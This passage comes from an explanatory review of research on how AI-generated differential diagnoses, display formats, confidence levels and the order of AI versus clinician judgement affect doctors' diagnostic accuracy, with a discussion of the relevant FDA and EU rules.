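| Share of cases with a correct diagnosis | With the AI's list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| List contained the right diagnosis | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| List did not contain it | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| All cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |

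None of these differences was statistically significant, but they were in the expected direction. A list that was right half the time helped in some cases, seems to have done harm in others, and made almost no difference overall.

If several doctors seeing the same patient all take alternative diagnoses from the same AI, their lists will resemble one another, which may also make it less likely that one of them thinks of a disease the AI left out. Harada and colleagues did not test this.

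### How complete the models' own lists are

An AI's list can widen a clinician's differential only if it includes diagnoses the clinician has missed. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, the models answered questions about the possible diagnoses, then the choice of tests, then the final diagnosis and treatment. They did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions.

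That figure sounds worse than it is because the scoring was very strict. The questions asked for every option that applied, and a model failed unless it chose all the correct options and no wrong ones. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the rest, would get all ten right on only about 20% of questions (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%. The models' accuracy across all types of question was between 81% and 90%.

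The same list can also pass or fail depending on how it is scored. Suppose the answer key for our patient with chest pain is heart attack, dissection and a clot in the lung, and a model lists only heart attack and dissection. The model fails by Rao and colleagues' rule. In the emergency department comparison by Brodeur and colleagues, a list succeeded if it contained the patient's actual diagnosis or one very close to it, so the same list would pass if the patient had a heart attack or dissection.

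Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", much as a clinician does in premature closure. The failure rate cannot establish this, because a model fails whether it lists one disease too many or one too few. The differential questions also came at the start of each case, when the model had the least information. The researchers left the models' optional reasoning settings and web search off, and no clinicians took the same test.

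In a regression on accuracy, the models still scored about 21 points lower on differential questions than on final diagnoses. A hospital that buys a model because it is good at final diagnoses should therefore check its differential lists separately, especially for missing dangerous diseases.

The user's instructions probably matter too. McDuff and colleagues told AMIE to be "diverse and thorough" and to give at least ten possible diagnoses, and specialists judged that 55% of its lists included every reasonable one.

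### What favours each outcome

Researchers have tested a few conditions that might determine whether a list widens or narrows a clinician's thinking. The most consistent is how certain the clinician already is. In the chest pain and constipation experiment by Kourtidis and colleagues, each extra point of certainty on the ten-point scale was associated with about 8% fewer findings requested and about one-third lower odds of changing the diagnosis, with or without a list. The researchers measured certainty but did not vary it, so the experiment does not show that lowering a doctor's certainty would make the doctor more open to other diagnoses.

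Experience matters too. Students gained the most from Iliad and QMR, and they added the most diagnoses, both useful and irrelevant, after using Isabel. In Harada and colleagues' study, the AI's list had no significant effect on which diagnoses the senior physicians wrote down, though only nine senior physicians took part. A list is likely to widen a novice's thinking more than an expert's, and the novice will need more help discarding diagnoses that do not fit.

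There is less evidence about the list itself. Friedman and colleagues found a significantly larger benefit from QMR than from Iliad, so the choice of program matters, but the two differed in too many ways to say why. Harada and colleagues' results suggest that a list usefully widens a clinician's thinking when it contains the right diagnosis and misleads when it does not. This is plausible, but their trial was too small to confirm it. One study has directly tested the effect of having the clinician's own diagnosis on the list, and it has the weaknesses already described.

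Other conditions are inferences. A short list should be easier to use than a long one, since doctors can keep only a few hypotheses in mind. Kourtidis and colleagues shortened their list from as many as 23 diagnoses to 12, but they changed the cases at the same time, so the effect of length can't be isolated. They also suspect that a list helps more when doctors are free to act on it. In earlier studies in which a list improved accuracy, doctors could ask whatever they liked, and in the two that used computer-simulated patients they asked an average of 19 questions per case. In the later experiments, they could request only seven findings, none of which would have settled the diagnosis. It probably also matters whether doctors see the list before or after forming a first diagnosis.

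Clinicians would probably also investigate more if each suggested disease came with the question or test that best distinguishes it from the leading diagnosis. Isabel's users got the diseases without the tests, and ordered few extra tests. The Spanish physicians got both, but nobody reported what the physicians asked. A trial could test this by giving two groups the same list, adding the distinguishing questions and tests for one group, and counting how many of the alternatives each group checked.

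## Choosing what to display: one answer, a list, reasons or a confidence level

The same model can show one diagnosis or several, ranked or unranked, with or without reasons or a confidence level. Each choice can affect how often clinicians adopt the model's correct suggestions and how often they adopt its wrong ones.

### Three formats tested on radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared display formats in a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, typing an answer after reading a short description and looking at one or two CT or MRI images. One group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, mistakes included, in one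 of three formats:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- the five likeliest diagnoses in order, each with a short justification
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, which researchers call a chain of thought.

| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Cases in which the model's leading diagnosis was right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
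| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (points) | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| Gave the model's leading diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Gave the model's leading diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges arise because the researchers reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.

Only the group that saw step-by-step reasons did significantly better than the group without AI. It also beat the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points and the list group by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

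The results only partly support that conclusion. Each format needed its own prompt, and the prompts changed how often the model was right. Radiologists who simply copied its leading diagnosis would have scored 80% with reasons, 75% with a single diagnosis and 65% with a list, so copying alone would have put the reasons group ahead. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasons gave the model's wrong answer about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. Seeing reasons may have made radiologists slightly more likely to accept correct advice, but there is little sign that it helped them spot mistakes.

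The researchers tried to remove the effect of the model's accuracy in two ways. Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the model was right. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers analysed only the cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy on those cases was 94% with reasons, 96% with a list, 90% with a single diagnosis and 78% without AI. The percentages imply that only eight cases remained, so this check could easily have missed a real benefit.

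The three groups rated the AI's help about equally, so a hospital cannot rely on users' opinions to choose a format.

### One diagnosis or several

A list can remind a doctor of a disease that a single answer would leave out. But in Spitzer and colleagues' trial, radiologists who saw a list were the most likely to repeat the model's mistakes. The researchers suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. They cite research on fault trees (branching diagrams of possible causes) as evidence that this illusion grows with the number of options.

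That cannot be the whole explanation. The list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, but in three of those the correct diagnosis was second. A doctor who missed it in those three cases could have found it without thinking beyond the list.

The gap between formats may also be smaller than it looks. The model's leading diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with a list, five with a single diagnosis and four with reasons, so one or two tempting wrong answers could have had a large effect. The radiologists never diagnosed the cases without the model, and some may have made the same mistakes on their own.

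Lists can help, since the internists who used AMIE's lists found many more correct diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that lists may suit more accurate models better. In their trial, the third, fourth and fifth suggestions were never right, so showing only the first two would have lost no correct diagnoses. A longer list is also more likely to include the clinician's own diagnosis, which may falsely reassure them. To choose a list length, a hospital could run the model on its own past cases and count how often each position holds the right diagnosis, checking separately for rare but dangerous diseases.

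### Ranked, alphabetical or random order

Ranking gives the doctor useful information. In the radiology trial, the first position held the right diagnosis in 65% of cases and the second in 15%. If the software had shuffled the five diagnoses, a doctor who could not tell the diseases apart would have picked the right one 16% of the time, compared with 65% by choosing the first on the ranked list.

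A ranked list encourages the doctor to stop at the first diagnosis. Alphabetical or random order gives no such cue, so the doctor has to judge each disease against the patient's findings. That should suit a doctor who knows the diseases well, but a novice may have only the ranking to rely on. The list that Kourtidis and colleagues showed family doctors was alphabetical, and Isabel's was not in order of likelihood. Neither study compared one order with another, so their results do not show which is better.

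A ranking may also look more precise than it is. Spitzer and colleagues point out that GPT-4 does not calculate explicit probabilities to order its list. The first two diagnoses might be almost equally likely, or one might be far more likely than the other.

The list could also be ordered by danger. For the man with chest pain, a heart attack may be the most likely diagnosis, but a torn aorta is among the most urgent to rule out. A screen could show likely diagnoses under one heading and dangerous ones under another, though designers would need to test whether doctors checked the second group.

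### Why reasons can make a wrong answer more convincing

A language model can write a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used one AI model to classify skin photographs and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, to explain the results. When the first model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match. GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or unclear.

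The researchers compared these reasons with heatmaps, similar images, and a prediction shown with only the model's confidence. Among 623 laypeople, the prediction and confidence alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 14.6 when it was wrong. Written reasons made people follow the AI more in both cases, increasing the changes to the 13 and 21 points that Columbia University reports. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found vague or generic reasons more convincing.

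Written reasons seemed to help the 153 primary care physicians least. They raised accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues think the physicians resisted wrong advice because of their expertise. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so there were few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change.

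Good reasons have also misled radiology readers. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study led by Jiyoung Song in which ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with help from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. Better reasons were associated with 21% lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion, but 71% higher odds of accepting a wrong one. In one case, the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, and described a well-defined nodule with strong, uneven enhancement on the scan. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion. The correct diagnosis was a different tumour, which grows from the lining of the lung. A description like this can be accurate without helping the reader tell the two tumours apart.

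Reasons can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians became significantly more confident when they used a system designed to show the basis of its predictions, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that showing explanations with an AI's answer did not improve accuracy over showing the answer alone.

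### When reasons help

Showing reasons should help most when checking them is easier than solving the case. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition.

Suppose a program suggests that the man with chest pain has a torn aorta because his blood pressure is much lower in one arm. The doctor can measure both arms in a couple of minutes. If the pressures are equal, the reason is false and the suggestion loses much of its support. If the program instead suggests a heart attack because "the overall picture is typical", the doctor can check that reason only by working through the whole diagnosis again.

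*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that explanations increased appropriate switching by 12% when they referred to specific evidence in the question. The task was not medical, and doctors often have to find the evidence themselves.

However, specific evidence can be hard to check. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports that physicians may rely too much on an AI that points to a specific area of an X-ray. A box around a shadow shows the doctor where to look, but the doctor must still work out what the shadow is. That may be why the heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

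The most useful reasons would therefore name findings that the doctor can check and that distinguish the suggested disease from the main alternative, including any findings against the suggestion. Xu and colleagues likewise propose that software should show similar cases or conflicting features when the clinician and the AI disagree.

### What a confidence level should mean

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the diagnoses it marks "90% sure" should be correct.

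Suppose two programs each make 200 diagnoses, marking 100 of them "90% sure" and the other 100 "60% sure". A doctor who would be right in 75 of each 100 cases unaided believes the labels, and so adopts the diagnoses marked 90% and ignores those marked 60%.

| | Calibrated program | Overconfident program |
|---|---|---|
| Right when "90% sure" | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Right when "60% sure" | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
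| Doctor using the labels | 90 + 75 = 165 of 200 | 70 + 75 = 145 of 200 |
| Doctor working alone | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 |

The calibrated program's labels help the doctor and the overconfident program's labels do harm, but calibration alone does not make labels useful. A third program could mark every diagnosis "75% sure" and be right in 150 of the 200 cases. It would be perfectly calibrated and as accurate as the first program, but its labels would not help the doctor decide when to follow it. A buyer should therefore ask how often the model is right at each confidence level, preferably for patients like the hospital's own.

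A model's stated confidence may not pass this test. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that several leading commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence.

### How people respond to a confidence level

Song's team found that readers had almost four times the odds of accepting a correct suggestion or rejecting a wrong one when the model's confidence was high. This does not show that displaying confidence helps, because a confident model is probably correct more often, and readers may find correct suggestions easier to judge even without seeing the model's confidence.

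Patel reanalysed decisions by 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. The odds that they did were almost 16 times as high when its confidence was above the median. But the AI may be most confident about patients with obvious disease, who need treatment anyway. Xu and colleagues showed a confidence level with their bare prediction, but did not compare it with the same prediction without one. To isolate the effect of displaying confidence, researchers would have to show clinicians identical suggestions with and without it.

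Studies outside medicine suggest that showing an AI's confidence level affects people, though not always usefully. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low (about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale). *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites research in which showing confidence helped people trust a model appropriately but did not by itself improve the decisions they made with it. The paper reports better decisions when a calibrated model's figures were adjusted using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities.

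Software can also use confidence to decide whether to show a suggestion. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) recommends this for advisory systems because clinicians have to verify every suggestion they see. If the calibrated program in the example showed only its "90% sure" diagnoses, the doctor would see 10 wrong suggestions instead of 50. But the program would also hide 60 correct ones, including some in cases the doctor would otherwise get wrong. Clinicians might also take a missing suggestion as reassurance, as the breast screening readers may have done when the AI left a cancer unmarked.

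### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, showing one diagnosis rather than several can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets four criteria. In brief, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information, offer recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them.

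The FDA said in its 2022 guidance that software giving one specific diagnosis did not qualify. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the FDA reasoned that automation bias may be more likely with a single output than with a list, because users are more likely to accept a single output without considering other information. The law firm Sidley objected in *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when one answer is by far the most likely.

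In January 2026, the FDA replaced that guidance with a new version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding. In the agency's presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that software giving one specific diagnosis still fails the third criterion. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example in the presentation is a program that usually lists several diagnoses but shows just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

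The FDA's 2026 guidance, reproduced in full in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), no longer links automation bias to single outputs, but it still warns that the bias increases when clinicians must act urgently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the FDA for citing only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute to support its concern about automation bias.

The FDA's example gives no figure for how improbable the alternatives must be. If developers use the model's confidence to decide which alternatives to show, an overconfident model will leave out some that the doctor needs to see. The policy does not cover image analysis or urgent decisions, so a program that diagnoses chest pain in an emergency department would probably remain a regulated device.

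The FDA also recommends that developers seeking the exemption explain in plain language how they built and tested their software. The output should show relevant gaps in the patient's data, such as missing values, and put the most useful information first to avoid overloading clinicians.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not prescribe a display format (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

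*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn doctors about over-reliance but cannot control how many patients a hospital makes them see in an hour.

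## Choosing who goes first: the clinician or the AI

A clinician can see the same AI suggestion before or after making their own assessment of the patient. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of software that finds small growths on lung scans, describes a product that radiologists can use either clinician-first, as a "second reader", or AI-first, as a "concurrent reader".

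### The case for each order

Showing the AI's suggestion first makes sense if a doctor's early hypotheses steer the rest of the consultation. For example, if a program suggests a torn aorta at the start of a consultation with a man who has chest pain, the doctor can ask whether the pain moved to his back. A suggestion at the end comes after the doctor has gathered evidence with another diagnosis in mind. Showing the suggestion first also saves a step, and it should raise accuracy if it makes clinicians follow a model that is right more often than they are.

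The main argument for having the clinician go first is that comparing two independent opinions can reveal mistakes in either one. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the clinician and the AI disagreed in 28, of which the AI was right in 19 and the clinician in 9. If seeing the AI's answer first makes the clinician adopt more of its answers, that would include both right and wrong ones.

| | Clinician-first | AI-first |
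|---|---|---|
| AI's answer adopted when only the AI was right | 12 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| AI's answer adopted when only the clinician was right | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Correct at the end | 84 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Disagreements anyone can see | 28 | 6 |

The two orders produce about the same number of correct diagnoses, so a trial that counted only those would show little difference. But showing the AI's suggestion first doubled the number of cases in which a wrong suggestion led the clinician to miss a diagnosis they would have made alone. It also hid most of the disagreements, which are the cases where a colleague's opinion or another test would be most useful. Agreement is less reassuring when the AI goes first. When the clinician and the AI reach the same answer independently, they are right in 66 of 72 cases (92%). In the AI-first column, they agree in 94 cases and are right in 82 (87%).

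### A list before the doctor asks anything

Kostopoulou's team tested the argument for early suggestions in a British trial, in which 297 family doctors each diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The doctors read a short introduction on a website, then asked a researcher questions by telephone, and the researcher displayed the answers. Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues then repeated the trial in Greece (*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, 2015).

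Some doctors worked unaided. Others saw a list of possible diagnoses (17 on average, in random order) for at least 20 seconds before asking any questions. The rest gave a diagnosis and a plan for the patient before seeing a list, and could then ask more questions or change their answer.

| | No list | List before any questions | List after a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 69% | 65% |
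| Plausible range | 60–67% | 66–73% | 62–70% |

Compared with no list, the early list significantly improved accuracy, by about one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, while the late list did not improve it significantly. The plausible ranges for the two lists overlap, so the trial is stronger evidence that an early list helps than that it works better than a late one.

The trial did not test timing alone, because the lists also differed in content. The early list reflected only the patient's background and main complaint, whereas the late list left out diseases that the doctor's own questions had made unlikely. For example, a doctor who had checked the chest wall and found no tenderness would not see inflammation of the rib cartilage on the late list.

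Still, a list tailored to the doctor's questions should have been more useful, if anything. It probably failed because the doctors had already committed to a diagnosis. In both countries, those who saw the list late rarely changed their diagnosis.

In Greece, where 150 family doctors took part, the early list raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 67%, compared with 31% in Britain. Pooling the two trials gives an increase of 40% (plausible range 13% to 67%). Both trials used the same cases, which favoured an early list. The list always included the right diagnosis, which no real program can guarantee. In every case, a more common disease also explained some of the symptoms, as when a patient with ovarian cancer seemed to have irritable bowel syndrome. In an ordinary surgery, a doctor's first guess will be right more often, so there will be fewer errors for a list to correct.

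The team then built the early list into a working record system, which 34 family doctors used with actors as patients. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 58% of consultations with the tool and 49.5% without it, and consultations with the tool were not significantly longer. The doctors always used the tool in the second of their two sessions, but their accuracy did not rise significantly within either session, so practice probably explains little of the gain. The experiment did not test a version that showed the list later. The tool also reordered its list as doctors entered symptoms, so its influence was not confined to the start.

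### Isabel after the main complaint or after the full history

*Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (2022) reports an experiment with Isabel, the program whose suggestions lengthened paediatricians' lists in the earlier British study. The 190 participants were students, residents and practising doctors from six Canadian medical schools. Each solved 16 written cases, using Isabel either after reading the main complaint or after reading the full history and examination.

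| | Isabel used early | Isabel used late |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses added per case | 2.32 | 0.89 |
| Increase in lists containing the right diagnosis | 7% | 8% |

Early use of Isabel added more than twice as many diagnoses as late use but was no better at getting the right one onto the list. If the increases are in percentage points, participants added about 33 diagnoses for each extra correct one with early use and about 11 with late use. This is unsurprising, since a program given only "chest pain" can't narrow the possibilities much. Early use lengthened the lists of students and residents most, while late use helped participants at every level include the right diagnosis.

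Late suggestions therefore helped the Canadian participants, though they had barely helped the family doctors in Britain and Greece. The task may explain the difference. The Canadian participants were writing a differential, so they could add a suggestion and keep their own ideas, whereas the family doctors had named a single diagnosis and would have had to give it up. Adding the right disease to a list is also a smaller achievement than choosing it, and the Canadian experiment did not measure whether participants would have treated the patient correctly.

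### Verdicts on images

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays of 40 dogs and decide which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI gave a confidence level for every finding and flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the output, and could then revise them.

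| | AI-first | Clinician-first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding when the AI flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only the findings on which the lead radiologist expected the least disagreement between experts.

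Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. The difference in overall agreement looks tiny because only 7% of the possible findings were present, and both groups correctly left most of the rest unmarked. The anchoring is clearer near the 60% confidence threshold, where the AI's flag appears even though its confidence has hardly changed. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for clinician-first radiologists.

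Recording an answer first protected the radiologists from some of the AI's mistakes, but mostly because they disregarded the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI's.

A rough calculation from the published figures shows that these radiologists lost accuracy by disregarding the AI. The AI was wrong on 6% of findings and the radiologists on 10%, and they disagreed on 11%. Because a finding is either present or absent, one side must be right in every disagreement. The AI was therefore right and the radiologist wrong on about 7.5% of all findings, and the reverse was true on about 3.5%. The radiologists hardly ever deferred to the AI, even though it was right in roughly two thirds of the disagreements.

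With so few participants, the differences in accuracy between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The correct answers are also uncertain, because they were decided by a majority vote of 10 to 13 radiologists who often disagreed. The anchoring was mostly limited to minor findings. When the AI flagged something that needed urgent care, AI-first radiologists reported it 67% of the time and clinician-first radiologists 65%.

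Xu and colleagues compared the two orders among the 153 primary care physicians who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. The AI-first group answered with the AI's prediction on the screen and again after it disappeared, while the other group answered alone and then with the prediction. The two groups' final accuracy differed by an estimated 2 points, well within what chance could produce.

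Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that the clinician go first, because letting the AI go first increased the share of physicians they call deferential. The increase was largest, at 19 points, among physicians who saw written reasons from a language model. According to Columbia University, the researchers had not expected the pattern to be so clear in experienced clinicians.

Their measure makes this result hard to interpret. They counted physicians as deferential if they missed every case the AI got wrong, and each physician typically saw only two or three such cases. A physician who ignored the AI completely, and was right 11.5% of the time like the unaided physicians, would miss both of two such cases, and so count as deferential, about 78% of the time (0.885²). The experiment also had only about 19 physicians for each combination of order and explanation, so a rise of 19 points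 amounts to three or four people.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* gives stronger support for having the clinician go first. In this experiment, physicians thought aloud as they made diagnoses. They received no advice, AI advice alongside the clinical information, or AI advice after making an initial diagnosis. They did best when the advice came after their initial diagnosis and worst without it. Those who diagnosed first worked through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect and gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

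These physicians took late advice seriously, whereas the veterinary radiologists almost ignored it. This is probably partly because the physicians saw the AI's reasoning, while the radiologists saw only a confidence level. Thinking aloud may also have mattered, since it is harder to overlook a contradiction while explaining one's reasoning than while working through 33 boxes on a form. If so, a hospital whose clinicians work silently may see less benefit.

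### Seventy clinicians and GPT-4

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders using a language model. They gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to complete up to six vignettes. The vignettes and scoring were the same as in the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 had barely helped, but this time Everett's team instructed GPT-4 to behave more like a colleague. It offered five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, and could compare its opinion with the physician's in a table, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

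In the AI-first group, 27 physicians entered the case into GPT-4 and saw its opinion before writing their own. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then gave GPT-4 the case and their answers. After reading its response, they had to revise or confirm their answers.

| | Conventional resources | Clinician-first | AI-first |
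|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Cases analysed | 146 | 146 | 108 |

Physicians scored clearly higher with either order than with conventional resources. The paper gives GPT-4's score on its own as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results, and reports a median of 89.5% elsewhere. Neither group of physicians outscored the model, whichever figure is used.

After adjustment, AI-first did 3.0 points better than clinician-first, with a plausible range from 1.7 points worse to 7.6 points better. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point gap, so it cannot show that the two orders are equally good. The result is compatible with a real difference of 5 points, which would matter to a hospital.

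AI-first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers that would most directly affect a patient's care. It led by 8.9 points (plausible range 1.1 to 16) on these answers, which carry 4 of the 19 marks, so the lead is worth about a third of a mark per case. The lead is also less certain than the range suggests. Everett and colleagues allowed for differences between physicians and between cases when they analyzed the total score, but for this comparison they used a simple t-test, which treats several cases from the same physician as if they came from different people. This was also one of several secondary comparisons, any of which might have shown a difference by chance.

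The 75% baseline is the average of the clinician-first physicians' own first answers, not the score of a separate group, so their improvement to 82% includes any gain from looking at the case again. Comparing the baseline with the AI-first group's 85% has a different weakness, because the two scores come from different people. The researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five physicians rather than individuals, and 56% of the AI-first group came from one Boston hospital, compared with 35% of the clinician-first group.

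The clinician-first physicians changed some of their answers after consulting GPT-4. Their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. These figures total 147, one more than the number of cases analysed, but scores clearly rose more often than they fell. Even the 14 physicians who asked GPT-4 nothing further revised some of their answers. The comparison table and the requirement to revise or confirm their answers may have made late advice harder to ignore than it was for the veterinary radiologists. This cannot be confirmed from the trial, because no clinician-first group worked without them.

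Faults in the software may have held the clinician-first group back. GPT-4 left out the comparison table in 10% of the group's cases, and it tended to repeat diagnoses the physician had already entered, which made its second opinion less independent. Six physicians in this group also did not always follow the procedure, for example by entering the vignette without their own answers.

The trial is also a poor test of anchoring on wrong advice. The researchers planted no errors, and GPT-4 alone scored at least 12 points more than physicians using conventional resources, so following it closely will usually help. A fairer test of the two orders would include cases in which the model is wrong.

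### Why the results seem to conflict

In some of these experiments, "AI-first" meant that the clinician saw a list of possible diagnoses before learning much about the patient. In others, it meant that the clinician saw the AI's conclusion together with all the evidence.

| | What the AI showed | What else the AI-first clinician had at that point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostopoulou and colleagues, and their British trial | Unranked list | Background and main complaint | Early list helped, late list did not clearly help |
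| *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* | List from Isabel | Main complaint | Both helped about equally |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Verdict on each finding | The whole X-ray | AI-first readers followed the AI more, right or wrong |
| Xu and colleagues | One diagnosis | The whole photograph | No clear difference in final accuracy |
| *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* | Advice with its reasoning | The clinical information | Clinician-first did better |
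| Everett and colleagues | Five ranked diagnoses and next steps | The whole case | AI-first slightly ahead, perhaps by chance |

A list shown before the doctor has a hypothesis adds diseases to consider. An unranked list does not favour any of them, and the doctor still has to ask the questions that tell them apart. The British family doctors who saw the early list gathered about as much information as those who saw none, so the list does not seem to have cut their enquiries short. A verdict shown with all the evidence is an alternative to the doctor's own judgement, and the doctor can accept it without working through that evidence. This difference could explain why early lists helped family doctors while early verdicts drew radiologists towards the AI's mistakes.

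This also fits the experiments by Kourtidis and colleagues, in which family physicians named a diagnosis before they saw a list, and the list did little to make them reconsider. Whether the doctor already has a hypothesis matters, rather than how early in the visit the list appears. Emergency physicians often have a hypothesis before they meet the patient, so even a list at the start may come too late for them.

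Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A trial could do so with four groups, showing the same AI's output either as an unranked list or as a single diagnosis, and either before the history or after the clinician's first answer. The AI would have to be wrong in some of the cases.

The better order also depends on how accurate the AI is. AI-first did slightly better in the experiments by Fogliato and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues, and in both the AI alone was more accurate than clinicians working alone. In Fogliato's experiment, seeing the AI first raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects were real and constant, AI-first would give more correct answers as long as the AI was right on more than two thirds of findings. A hospital might still prefer clinician-first if the AI's mistakes tended to be the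 dangerous ones.

### Time and acceptance

The evidence is mixed on whether asking clinicians to answer first takes longer. The veterinary radiologists took about the same time in either order, with a median of 152 seconds per image for AI-first and 139 for clinician-first. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial averaged 631 seconds per case for AI-first and 688 for clinician-first, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded the six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. An extra minute and a half per patient would matter in a crowded emergency department.

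Having the clinician answer first can also make the software seem less useful. The veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's output first said that it had helped with 36% of the images, compared with 17% for those who answered first. When asked whether it had made them faster, the two groups gave average ratings of 4.2 and 2.5 out of 7, respectively. Fogliato and colleagues think that reopening a finished judgement feels like an interruption, and suggest that this is also why the radiologists who answered first revised so little.

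Other clinicians have not shared this dislike. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 95% of the clinician-first physicians and 96% of the AI-first physicians said they would use the tool in their daily work, although volunteers for a study of AI probably like it more than most. Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022), in *Painting the black box white*, had 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 heart tracings with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Trust in such systems rose significantly among those who answered before the AI, and by the end it was about the same in both groups.

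### Using both orders in one visit

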